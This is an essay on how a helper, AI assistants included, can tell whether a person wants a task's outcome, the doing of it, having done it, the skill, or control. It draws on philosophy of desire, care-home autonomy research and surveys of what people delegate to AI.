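# Telling whether a person wants an outcome or wants to do the task themselves

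## Wanting a result, wanting to do something, and wanting to have done it

Someone who asks for help with a task may want only the result, may want to do the task themselves, or may want to have done it themselves. A helper who mistakes one of these wants for another can do good work and still leave the person without what they wanted. Teachers, parents and colleagues have always faced this problem, and it now arises for AI assistants too, since they can carry out many requests from start to finish. Philosophers of desire and action have worked out most of the distinctions needed to deal with it.

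Three people might ask for help with a wedding speech for different reasons. Tom is organising his cousin's wedding and wants the guests to hear a good speech. He would be happy for the bride's sister to supply one instead. Ruth is speaking at her brother's wedding and has set aside a few evenings to go through old letters and find the words. Those evenings are a large part of what she is looking forward to. Sam, the father of a bride, hates writing and expects to suffer over every line, but he wants to be able to say truthfully, for the rest of his life, that he wrote the speech for his daughter's wedding.

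All three might type the same sentence to a helper. If the helper sends back an excellent finished speech, Tom has what he wanted. Ruth has to ignore it to keep her evenings. Sam wanted to give a speech he had written himself, and if he reads this one out, he won't have done that.

### What satisfies each want

Tom wants the result, so his want can be satisfied no matter who brings it about. Ruth wants to do the task, so only doing it herself can satisfy her want. Sam wants to have done it, so he must write the speech himself, whether or not he enjoys writing it.

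Ruth and Sam are easy to confuse because both have to do the work. Suppose each of them woke up to find they had written the whole speech the day before and forgotten doing it. Sam would be relieved, but Ruth would feel she had missed the writing. Or suppose the couple called off the wedding with both speeches half written. Ruth would still have had some of what she wanted from her evenings, but Sam would have no finished speech he could say he had written.

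Sam's attitude is common among writers. People often credit Dorothy Parker with saying that she hated writing but loved having written. The quotation site WIST traces the thought to the novelist Frank Norris, in a letter that a magazine printed in 1915, after his death: "Don't like to write, but like having written." Norris still wrote a lot. In the part of the letter reproduced in the blog post *I Hate to Write, but I Love Having Written*, he counts forty short stories and five novels in three years. In one sense he must have wanted to write, since nobody can have written without writing, but he wanted it only as a means to having written. A ghostwriter could not have given him that, though he might have been glad of anything that made the work go faster.

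Wanting to do something does not require enjoying it. A son may insist on writing his father's eulogy, find the work miserable throughout, and still turn down a friend who offers to write it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting something means being disposed to act to bring it about, whether or not pleasant thoughts come with it. On a rival theory, pleasure is essential, but it is pleasure at seeming to have what one wants. The son can be pleased that he is the one writing the eulogy and still hate writing it. So a helper cannot conclude from someone's complaints about a task that they would like to be rid of it.

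A person can also have several of these wants at once. Ruth wants her evenings free, and she wants the speech to be good. People may also want to learn a skill by doing the task, so that they can do similar tasks later, or to decide how the task is done without necessarily doing it themselves.

### Nozick's two machines

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) uses two thought experiments to isolate the desire to do something. In the better-known one, neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person likes. The person floats in a tank, wired up, but believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and while inside do not know they are in a tank. Nozick asked whether anyone would plug in for life, and expected most readers to refuse. Part of his explanation was that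 people want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them. He added that people want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and that the machine limits them to a man-made reality.

Nozick introduced a second device, the result machine, to answer the suggestion that the experience machine lacks only results, since it changes nothing outside the tank. The result machine produces in the world any result the person would have produced, so other people can read the novel.

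The usual complaints about handing work over don't apply to this machine, because its output is exactly what the person would have made and so cannot be worse or less like them. If Ruth had one, it would print the same speech she would have written, word for word, but she would still miss the evenings of writing it. Sam would be no better off, because he still would not have written the speech. An experience machine could give him a vivid memory of writing it, but that memory would be false. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about all such machines was "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that perhaps people desire to live, "an active verb", themselves.

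Nozick asked in a parenthesis why people want this but did not answer, and he gave the result machine only a few sentences. His evidence is the reader's reaction to the idea of spending a whole life in the tank. That reaction is good evidence that many people want some things to be their own doing, but little evidence of which things. Many people who would refuse a lifetime on the result machine would gladly use it for a tax return. When he returned to the experience machine in 1989, Nozick allowed that limited spells on it might be acceptable. He also made the stronger claim that a connection to reality matters whether or not a person desires it. A helper who acted on that claim against someone's wishes would risk paternalism, which means replacing a person's judgement with one's own, for their good, in a matter that is theirs to decide.

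### Desires with "I" in them

In an essay on egoism and altruism in *Problems of the Self* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an egoist is distinctive in that all his desires are for things for himself. To make this exact, Williams rewrote every want in the form "I want that *p*", where *p* is the state of affairs that would satisfy the want. A want is an I-desire if *p* must be stated using "I" or a related word such as "my", and a non-I desire otherwise. Someone who wants the sideboard to be kept polished has a non-I desire, as does someone who wants a picture to hang where it shows to better effect, even if they will never see it there.

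The wording of a want does not show whether a person wants an outcome or wants to bring it about themselves, because one desire can depend on another. Williams's egoist wants Smith to pay some money into the bank. That desire has no "I" in it, but he has it only because he wants to receive the money, and he would stop caring what Smith did if the money reached him another way. An I-desire can also depend on a desire with no "I" in it. Suppose a man wants to help someone, which Williams writes as "I want that I help them". He may want only to do the helping himself, in which case he would have no desires left about the situation if he could not help. Or he may want to help because he wants the person to be helped, in which case anyone's help will do. Williams cautioned that telling the two apart need not be at all easy.

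Tom and Sam differ in this way, though either might say "I want to write a speech". Tom wants the guests to hear a speech, so once somebody else has provided one, he no longer wants to write it. Sam would still want to write one, however many speeches other people wrote.

Williams drew his distinction to discuss egoism, and a helper has to adapt it. A man who wants his own kitchen to be clean has an I-desire, yet a cleaner can satisfy it. His desire refers to him as the kitchen's owner, but the helper needs to know whether it also refers to him as the person who cleans it. The desire for credit raises a similar difficulty. Williams mentions Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to gain a place in history, but sets the case aside as peculiar because such a man desires a state of affairs in which people mention him. A guest of honour who wants everyone to *think* that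 he wrote his own speech has a similar desire. He wants a result, and a discreet ghostwriter can supply it. Sam's desire is different because it depends on what he actually did.

### What a desire is a desire for

Williams's formula assumes, as most theories of desire do, that every desire is a desire for something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might be satisfied by owning a cup of tea without drinking it, by drinking one some day, or only by drinking one soon. There is a fact about which of these would satisfy her, and the natural way to state it is that she wants it to be the case that she drinks a cup of tea in the near future. On this view, wanting to act is also wanting something to be the case, so Ruth's desire to write the speech is a desire that she write it.

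Even a careful statement of what someone wants may leave out a condition. Nora might say she didn't get what she wanted if the tea is stale, or if a robber brought it. People who ask for a speech may also care where it comes from and not think to mention it.

Some philosophers doubt that wanting to do something means wanting that something be the case. H. A. Prichard gave an early reason for doubt in *Moral Obligation*, where he argued that a person can act without desiring the change that the action brings about. He said that a golfer who putts wants only to cause the ball to fall into the hole and has no desire for the fall itself. John Cook Wilson had proposed that the golfer does desire the fall, but as something caused by his own action and so as a part of it. Prichard replied that the fall is at best an effect of the action, not a part of it, and that the golfer could be said to desire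 it only if he wanted it to happen regardless of what caused it. The same condition distinguishes wanting a result. Prichard probably overstated the case, since a golfer with money on the putt may be very glad if a gust of wind blows the ball in, although a golfer who is there for the game gains nothing from it.

The contemporary philosopher Talbot Brewer goes further. A review of his book *The Retrieval of Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that the desire to philosophise is normally a desire for the activity itself, whose ideals attract the person, and not a desire that one philosophise. Brewer has in mind activities such as conversation, friendship and art, whose value nobody can fully grasp at the start and which people come to understand better by engaging in them. The reviewer objects that an account of action needs desires *to* do things, which a person can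 fulfil or fail to fulfil. Someone who desires to write a paper fulfils that desire by writing it, but it is hard to see how an attraction to an ideal could be fulfilled or thwarted in that way.

A parallel dispute concerns intentions. *Propositionalism about intention* argues that people intend acts, or "do-ables", and puts the burden of proof on those who think that people intend something to be the case. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, takes the opposite side. He distinguishes a desire for some state of affairs, which is satisfied however that state comes about, from an intention, which succeeds as an achievement only if the state comes about through the agent. Ferrero places this requirement in the nature of intending, not in what is intended. He also allows that people can achieve their goals through others, or even by watching events go well while standing ready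 to step in. Tom can therefore achieve a good wedding by getting someone else to write the speech, but Sam cannot achieve his goal that way, because he wants to have done the writing himself.

The helper doesn't need to settle these disputes. Whether Ruth's desire is that she write the speech or its object is the writing itself, a speech written by someone else won't satisfy it. Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, makes a related point in defence of the standard view. Brewer had objected that someone might want to go fishing for the tasty trout, the beautiful mountains or the chance to wade in a cool stream, and that "I want that I fish" doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Sinhababu answers that "I want to fish" doesn't either, and that both sides have to look for a more basic desire behind the wish to fish. A friend deciding whether to buy the person fish also has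 to look for that desire.

If Brewer is right that the value of an activity becomes clear only as a person does it, Ruth may not be able to say beforehand what her evenings are for. A vague answer from her would not show a helper that she wants them any less.

### Four forms of help

Most current AI assistants run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The user types or speaks a request, and the assistant replies with prose, advice or computer code, or takes actions in other software connected to it. An assistant can write a presentable wedding speech in seconds, so for that task it works rather like a result machine, though the speech may not be the one its user would have written.

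An assistant can complete the task, share it, coach the person, or stand back. If it completes the task, it does all of it, and Tom receives a speech. If it shares the task, it does part of it, perhaps writing the opening or tidying a rough draft, and leaves the rest to the person. For Sam, the definitions above don't specify how much of the text can come from elsewhere before "I wrote it" stops being true. If it coaches, it guides the person through the work, for instance by asking Ruth which of her brother's letters made her laugh, while she writes every sentence. If it stands back, it leaves the task to the person, even if it could have produced a draft quickly.

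## Questions that separate the wants

A helper can use hypothetical questions to tell one want from another. Each of these changes one thing about the situation, such as who does the work or what becomes of it afterwards:

- If someone else had finished it by tomorrow, would the want be gone?
- If you did it and the product then disappeared, would you have gained anything?
- Would hearing the answer spoil it?
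- If you already had the skill, would you still want to do it?
- If you chose every detail and someone else carried it out, would that do?
- Which parts would you hand over?

A helper doesn't have to ask any of these questions aloud. Answering them takes time and patience, so a helper will often have to infer the likely answers from what it already knows. People can also ask themselves these questions before they ask for help.

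### If someone else had finished it

Tom would say yes to this question, while Ruth and Sam would say no. But a person may also say no because they doubt anyone else would do the job well. To rule that out, the helper can add that the finished speech would be exactly the one the person would have written, a condition taken from Nozick's result machine. Someone who then says yes was worried about quality.

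A want can also end without being satisfied. If a friend finishes someone's crossword, that person stops wanting to solve it because nothing is left to solve. So it is safer to ask whether the person would have what they wanted than whether they would still want it.

### If the product disappeared

Suppose a laptop fails the night before the wedding and the speech is lost. Tom would have nothing, but Ruth would still have had the evenings she spent writing. Sam would be somewhere in between, because he would have written a speech for his daughter's wedding but she would never have heard it. A person who would still have gained something wants more than the result, though the answer doesn't show what else they want.

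MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* describes a related distinction from the philosopher Kieran Setiya's book *Midlife*. Telic activities, from the Greek *telos* (goal), are projects that aim to finish something, such as building a shed, so someone who gives up halfway has no shed. Atelic activities, such as walking, parenting or spending time with friends, have no built-in end point, so someone who turns back halfway through a stroll has still had a stroll.

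This matters because helpers naturally measure help by the time it saves. Saving time helps someone who wants a finished shed, since they get it sooner. But someone out for a stroll isn't trying to get anywhere, so a lift would only take away the walk.

A helper can't decide which tasks to complete just by checking whether they are telic, though. Writing a speech is telic, since it is over once the speech is written, but Ruth still wants to do it. Setiya says that most of what people do at any given time fits both descriptions. He has no plans to stop writing philosophy articles, but for him the point is to be doing philosophy and not just to get the article done. The helper therefore has to find out which side of the activity this person cares about. Setiya advises people who feel hollow in the middle of successful lives to look for the atelic side of what they already do, but someone struggling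 with a tax return may not welcome that advice.

### If hearing the answer would spoil it

Some people, such as crossword solvers, readers of detective stories and anyone working through a mathematical puzzle for fun, want to find the answer themselves. Telling them the answer by mistake is hard to undo. A writer can delete an unwanted draft and start again, but a solver who has read the solution can't simply forget it.

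These people are also easy to misread because they ask for the answer, or at least say they are trying to get it. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, explains how someone can pursue a goal in earnest without caring much about it. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Marathon runners don't particularly want to be at the finish line, since they could get there more easily by taxi. Unlike in ordinary work, where people choose the means for the sake of the end, players take up an end, such as getting a ball through a hoop, because they want to do what it requires of them.

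In Nguyen's account, an achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money. A striving player takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. His example is racquetball, which he took up with his wife for their health and enjoyment. If they were evenly matched and a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he should accept if he wanted to win as many games as possible. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would make the games lopsided and less fun. A friend who heard him say "I'm trying to beat my wife at racquetball" and booked the lessons would have mistaken his stated goal for his real one.

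Watching Nguyen play would not correct the mistake, because during a match he tries wholeheartedly to win. He argues that striving players have to, since nobody can become absorbed in a struggle while remembering that its goal is a pretext. A ten-year-old in one of his stories missed this. The boy enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father free cash so he could bankrupt him again. If someone interrupts a striving player to ask what they want, the player may sincerely answer that they want to win. The helper will learn more by asking before or after the game, when the player doesn't care about the score. Nguyen calls goals like these "disposable ends". At a board game night, people who had never thought about green tokens will worry about them all evening and then put them away in a plastic bag.

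Nguyen thinks people can approach hiking, jazz and academic research in the same spirit. He says he values philosophy partly for the truth and partly for the moment when the pieces fall into place. A colleague who handed him a finished argument would give him the truth without that moment. Camp, replying to Nguyen, points out that people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for the sake of health or company. If Camp is right, a helper will meet this pattern well outside games. Someone who joins a knitting circle for the company is trying to make a scarf, but a friend who buys them one hasn't given them the company they joined for.

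The knitter and the racquetball player both want something beyond the activity itself. Nguyen says that people can strive for its own sake or for something that follows from it, such as fitness. A helper who hears "I only run for my health" should therefore not conclude that the person wants a result someone else could bring about. Nguyen's examples show that such motives exist and make sense, but not how common they are among people asking for help. The examples also don't show that everyone who plays is striving, since a person can play poker both for the money and for the joy of the struggle.

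### If you already had the skill

Suppose a woman is about to start a job that involves public speaking, and she volunteers to write a speech for a friend's wedding as practice. If she woke up tomorrow as an accomplished speechwriter, she would gladly let someone else take over, because she wants the skill and writing this speech is only her way of getting it. If Ruth became as skilled overnight, she would keep writing her letters and might enjoy them more.

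A different task will often serve a learner just as well. The woman might be as happy to practise on a retirement speech, and happier if it came with feedback, but Ruth has no use for a retirement speech.

A skill is like a result in that it is a lasting state of the person, and a learner would usually be content to get it from a pill if one existed. Since none does, she has to do some of the work herself, and a finished speech helps her only if she studies it. She may still want a lot of explanation. Hearing how a speechwriter comes up with an opening line could be just what she needs, but it would spoil the task for someone who was enjoying working it out.

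### If you chose and someone else carried it out

If a person would be content to choose every detail while someone else did the work, they want control. Much of the thinking about this desire comes from the care of older and disabled people, many of whom can decide how they want to live but need others to carry out their decisions.

In 1988 the ethicist Bart Collopy argued that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can begin with a failure to draw basic distinctions. One of these is between decisional autonomy, making decisions, and executional autonomy, carrying them out. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, counts people who can make decisions but can't carry them out among the hardest cases for their carers. Professionals do not always separate the two kinds of autonomy. In interviews reported in *Older adult health and primary care*, a nurse described autonomy as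 shopping, showering and cooking without depending on anyone, while a geriatrician described it as the ability to decide what happens in one's own life. The geriatrician thought that a person who depends physically on someone else can still have full autonomy.

The independent-living movement, in which disabled people campaign for self-determination, agrees with the geriatrician. Ratzka (2003), in *What is Independent Living*, writes that independent living means demanding the same choices and control in everyday life that non-disabled people take for granted. It does not mean wanting to do everything by oneself or needing nobody. In a 2017 general comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities likewise warned against reading independence solely as the ability to carry out daily activities alone. Its examples of what people should be able to decide include when to go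 to bed, whether to keep pets, and whether to have candles on the table.

Ratzka also says that disabled people are the best experts on their own needs, which is a different reason for wanting control. Nozick's condition separates the two reasons. People who want control only because others get things wrong would be satisfied with a helper who always produced exactly what they would have chosen. That helper would not satisfy people who want the same standing as their neighbours, because somebody else would still be running their lives. A helper who is very good at predicting preferences may be tempted to treat every wish for control as a wish to avoid other people's mistakes.

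Some people want to do things for themselves as well as have a say in them. More than half of the 41 studies reviewed in *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* show that both are essential to residents. One person waiting for a swallowing test after a stroke said, "I would love to be able to walk to the toilet on my own." A carer who came whenever they called would give them control over the trip, but this person hoped to walk there on their own.

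### Which parts would you hand over?

Most tasks have parts, and people may want different things from each. In *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023) followed 17 residents of two Dutch care units for about three hours each and briefly interviewed those who could answer questions. One woman precisely applied her own lipstick and blusher and put on her jewellery, all with one hand, and chose between three perfumes. Another relied on a nurse for her morning care but checked that her hair was properly combed at the neck. A third left her clothes entirely to her daughter, who visited daily and chose what she would wear. "I never have to ask", she said. All three were getting ready for the day, but the first did the work herself, the second left the work to a nurse but still decided whether it was done properly,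 and the third handed over both the work and the decisions.

When people accept support willingly, researchers call it autonomous reliance. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, found that some residents were happy to let others prepare and serve their food, while others wanted to make their own beds or arrange their own closets. They also pooled 18 studies and found that residents who experienced more autonomy tended to report greater wellbeing (a correlation of 0.33, which they count as relatively large) and more willingness to rely on staff (0.39), so wanting control and accepting help can evidently go together. These correlations do not show that autonomy causes wellbeing. They also cannot show whether deciding or doing mattered more, because the studies measured autonomy in several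 ways, including feeling heard and enjoying what one does.

People may also agree to hand over a task because they are under pressure. Maitland describes Mrs Moran, an 88-year-old with heart failure who lived up a flight of stairs. She turned down her son's offer to buy her a flat across the street in a building with a lift. After more discussion with her worried children, she reluctantly agreed to wear an alarm and to go downstairs only when one of them was there. She was conceding to her family, so her agreement doesn't mean that she had never cared about fetching the post herself.

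### Five people who want a website

Suppose five people each type "help me build a website" to an AI assistant. A baker wants customers to be able to find the opening hours. A retired engineer wants an absorbing project for the winter. A novelist hates computers but wants to be able to tell readers he built the site himself. A trainee hopes to become a web developer. A photographer cares a lot about how her pictures look and has no interest in code.

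| | Baker | Engineer | Novelist | Trainee | Photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else finishes it by tomorrow. Is that what you wanted? | Yes | No, I'd have nothing to do | No, I couldn't say I built it | No, I'd have learned nothing | No, I wouldn't have chosen anything |
| You build it and it disappears. Have you gained anything? | No | Yes, a good winter | A little, since I did build it | Yes, the next one will be easier | No, nobody would see the pictures |
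| Would hearing how to fix a fault spoil it? | No | Yes, finding it is the fun | No, please tell me | No, if I understand why it works | No |
| If you already had the skill, would you still want to build it? | No | Yes, I already have it | Yes, and I'd be done sooner | No, I'd be applying for jobs | No |
| You choose every detail and someone else builds it. Would that do? | Yes, but I'd rather not choose | No | No | No | Yes |
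| Which parts would you hand over? | All of it | Paying for the web address | As much as I honestly can | What I can already do | All the code |
| **What the person wants** | **The result** | **To do it** | **To have done it** | **The skill** | **Control** |

Four of the five people say no to the first question, so that answer alone shows only that the assistant should not build the whole site unprompted. The assistant can then identify the photographer by asking about choosing every detail, and the trainee by asking about already having the skill. The engineer and the novelist are harder to tell apart because both insist on building the site. But the engineer wants to be left to find the faults, while the novelist would like to hear the solution at once.

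### Mixed, unknown and changing wants

Real people will not fit the columns neatly. The engineer may also want his grandchildren to use the site, and then he would mind if it vanished in the spring. When someone has several wants, a yes or no doesn't show how much each one matters, so it may help to ask what they would miss most. The question about handing over parts also helps, because a person can choose to keep the design, for example, and give away the rest without explaining why.

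Some people do not know the answers to these questions. Answering a hypothetical question requires a prediction, and someone who has never built a website can hardly know whether they would enjoy it. Habit can also keep people from knowing. The philosopher George Agich, whose work Maitland discusses, argued that most everyday decisions express a person's habits and disposition without any critical reflection. Someone who has always made her own bed may never have asked herself whether she likes doing it, likes it done her way, or just wants a tidy room, and her answer may change each time she is asked. Some people cannot answer in words at all. The woman who did her own make-up in the study by van Loon and colleagues had aphasia, a loss of language, and the researcher did not interview her, but she made her wishes very clear without speech.

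Even a correct answer can go out of date. A trainee who has been learning happily all week may, at midnight before a deadline, want only a site that works. The novelist might find in the third week that he has begun to like the work. One care-home resident quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues said her view of living there had changed since she arrived, because she now felt more at home. Helpers who rely on what they remember about a person can miss such changes, or may have been wrong from the start. During the Dutch study, a volunteer wheeled one resident to a table of bingo cards and told her, "You always liked bingo." A few minutes later, an occupational therapist moved her to another table, explaining that the resident liked quizzes. There she got every question about songs right and sang along loudly.

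## What surveys and usage records show about the tasks people want to keep

When someone new asks for help, a helper knows what the task is before it knows much about the person. Researchers have asked almost 3,000 people how much of particular tasks they would give to an AI, and the AI company Anthropic has sorted large samples of real conversations by how much users handed over. The answers and conversations show some tendencies, but people disagree so much about the same tasks that a helper can learn only a little about what someone wants from the task alone.

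### Nine areas of everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI. They described 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one randomly chosen task per area. For each task, they asked how much of it the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

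| Area | Two of the five tasks | Average desired automation (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments; drafting messages | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards; finding instructions for a DIY project | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; planning small repairs | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions; budgeting | 2.07 |
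| Workplace | Sorting receipts for expenses; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication; planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles; designing a game | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

People were more willing to hand over booking a hotel than keeping a journal, but the area mattered much less than the ranking suggests. The published figures imply that the nine areas together account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. The rest comes from differences between people and between tasks in the same area. In personal finance, for example, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks, because each had fewer than 60 ratings on average.

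It can also be hard to say which area a task belongs to. A wedding speech could count as creative writing or as communication, which includes drafting messages. A helper would start from an average of 1.93 in the first case and 2.37 in the second, though Tom, Ruth and Sam want the same things either way.

### Why people would hand over "learning"

Learning came third, and only 9.7% of answers there were "none", the lowest share in any area. The tasks in this area suggest that the low share doesn't mean people are happy to have their learning done for them. One task was making flashcards, quizzes and mind maps from study materials. A student can hand over all of that and still do all of the studying. Another was finding step-by-step guidance for a hobby project, and someone who hands over the search still expects to do the project.

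A third task was studying and practising a language. An AI can't learn Spanish for someone, so people who wanted an AI to do a lot of this task must have meant something like teaching. One respondent wanted a system that would "adapt to my level and track my progress". People also trusted AI most with learning, of everything in the survey, and worried least about privacy there, which would raise the figure regardless of what they wanted to do themselves.

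The low figure for mental health is just as hard to interpret. Some people probably want to write their own journal because they work out what they feel by writing. Others may not want a company's software to read it. Trust in AI was lowest in this area, and concern about privacy was as high as for personal finance.

### Trust and fulfilment

Wheeler and colleagues then used a statistical model with many factors to look for attitudes that went with wanting more automation. Trust in the AI had the strongest link. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.473 points more desired automation. Each extra point of people's worry that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully do the task went with only 0.077 points less. From the lowest to the highest rating, the model predicts a difference of about 1.9 points for trust and 0.3 for worry.

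Taken at face value, these numbers mean that people keep tasks mainly because they doubt the AI, and much less because they want to do the tasks themselves, but they may understate the second reason. The question about fulfilment probably misses much of what Ruth wants, because she can look forward to writing one speech without worrying that her whole life would be duller if an AI could write speeches. The model also included how far people wanted the AI to take the lead, which had a fairly strong link of its own (0.200 points). Someone who wants to do a task will seldom want an AI to lead it, so part of the link with wanting to do the task may have been counted under leadership.

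People who wanted little or no automation could choose "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason. That answer would be the most useful for telling whether someone wants to do the task or wants the outcome, but Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many people chose it.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people to suppose that an AI could do the task completely, but not that it would do it well. A low rating can therefore mean that a person wants to do the task themselves or that they don't trust an AI to do it properly. Adding Nozick's condition, that the result would be exactly what the person would have produced, would remove most of the effect of distrust on the ratings.

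### What people said they wanted the AI to do

Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 answers they could classify, 66.2% asked for assistance, such as suggestions, explanations or work alongside the person, and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or take some action itself. Both figures include the 25.6% that asked for both, so about 41% asked only for assistance and about 22% asked only for the AI to act.

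Many of those who asked for both wanted to hand over the work but keep a decision for themselves. One person wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". That person wanted control over their diary and showed no sign of wanting to phone the clinic.

The particular task seemed to make a bigger difference here. Respondents wanted the AI to act by itself in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of answers about translation, but they asked for assistance in 91.9% of answers about support in emotional distress. Each percentage is based on a few dozen answers at most, and one researcher classified the answers. People who wanted no automation never saw the question, so the results leave out those most likely to want to keep the whole task. "Assistance" covers both sharing a task and coaching someone through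 it, so a person who asked for it might want to learn or might just think that working with the AI will produce a better result.

### Tasks at work

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, put almost the same question to 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They first asked the workers to consider whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less.

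Workers most often wanted automation to free their time for higher-value work, a reason they gave in 69.4% of the favourable or middling ratings. Many therefore wanted to hand over one task so that they could do another themselves.

Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant to have their tasks automated, and rated only 17.1% of them above the midpoint for desired automation. Some divided their work with AI. "I create my design by myself. For research, I use AI," one said. Across all occupations, workers tended to want less automation of the tasks they enjoyed more, but the link was modest (a correlation of -0.28, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none).

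In short spoken interviews, 28.0% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Among them, 45.0% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23.0% feared that it would replace them, and 16.3% felt that it lacked human qualities, including some who worried about losing creative control. Fear of replacement can make people want to keep a task even if they neither enjoy it nor learn from it. For example, a clerk may insist on processing every invoice because that is what the company pays him to do.

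Shao and colleagues also report that, for 47.5% of tasks, workers want more human involvement than AI experts consider necessary. However, they asked workers how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. The retired engineer who wants a winter project could truthfully answer that an AI needs no help from him to build a website, and still want to build it himself. Wheeler and colleagues used nearly the same wording to measure "desired collaboration", which may be why their measure had no clear link with how much automation people wanted.

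### Tasks that feel pointless

A worker can feel very differently about two tasks in the same job. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, mention a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. They asked 202 US workers to rate tasks they knew well (171 in all) against five statements based on David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which are jobs that workers themselves experience as meaningless. Two of the statements were that the task feels pointless and that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it.

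Workers most wanted to hand over the tasks they thought pointless. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average), desire for automation was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. This result comes from comparing people who rated the same task, so hearing a person call a task pointless would help a helper judge whether that person wants to hand it over, even if it already knew what people in general thought of the task.

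The finding may not carry over to leisure. Most of the statements concern whether a task achieves anything, and at work, people who think a task achieves nothing usually have little other reason to do it. A crossword fits the statements well, since nothing important would change if its solver stopped, but the solver still wants to do it. Ghia and colleagues also point out that a task can feel meaningless to the worker but still serve a purpose, such as keeping an organisation accountable, so wanting to be rid of the work doesn't mean that nobody needs the result.

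### How little people agree

The idea of asking people which tasks AI should do, not only which it can do, predates current assistants. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors affect whether people will delegate a task: their motivation, the task's difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the AI. They recognized that doing a task differs from having the result, and thought an aspiring writer was unlikely to get the same satisfaction from handing the writing over, however good machine writing became.

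They tested the framework on 100 tasks, with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person considered one task and chose between doing it alone, leading with help from an AI, letting the AI lead, and leaving everything to the AI. The most popular choice was to lead with help. No task had an average answer close to full automation.

Trust was again the factor most closely linked to people's choices, followed by whether the task required social skills or creativity. Motivation was at most weakly linked to those choices. Agreement with a statement about feeling motivated to do the task even without needing to, because it was fun, interesting or meaningful, had a correlation of -0.104 with willingness to delegate, which was not significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for multiple tests. A statement about wanting to master the task instead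 of just completing it had no significant link at all.

This is weak evidence that such motives don't matter. People might choose to lead the writing with an AI's help because they want to write, or because they want a better text than the AI would produce alone. When most people choose this option, their choice is little help in telling those motives apart.

Lubars and Tan also measured how much people agreed about the same task, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When people imagined doing the task themselves, the score was 0.063. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were two of the most disputed tasks. When people imagined asking someone else to do the task, the score was somewhat higher, at 0.174, perhaps because their own likes and dislikes no longer affected their answers. These scores are rough, with only five people per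 task, but they fit the later survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which the area of life explained little.

### What people ask for in practice

These surveys all concern imagined help, while usage records show what people request when real help is available. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, publishes the most detailed series, the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses software to sort conversations into five types. Two count as automation, in which the user either gives an order that Claude carries out or sends the work back with corrections until it is done. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user develops work together with Claude, asks for feedback on their own work, or asks Claude to explain something.

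In its January report, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations on its main website in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. The share in which users simply gave an order had risen from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fallen to 32% by November. People are unlikely to have changed what they want from their tasks so quickly in both directions. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found another slight rise in augmentation, mainly because more people asked for feedback or explanations.

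People who had signed up at least six months earlier gave plain orders less often than newer users (29.4% of the time versus 38.1%), according to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job*. The longer-term users may have learned to get more out of collaborating, or early adopters may have been different from the start.

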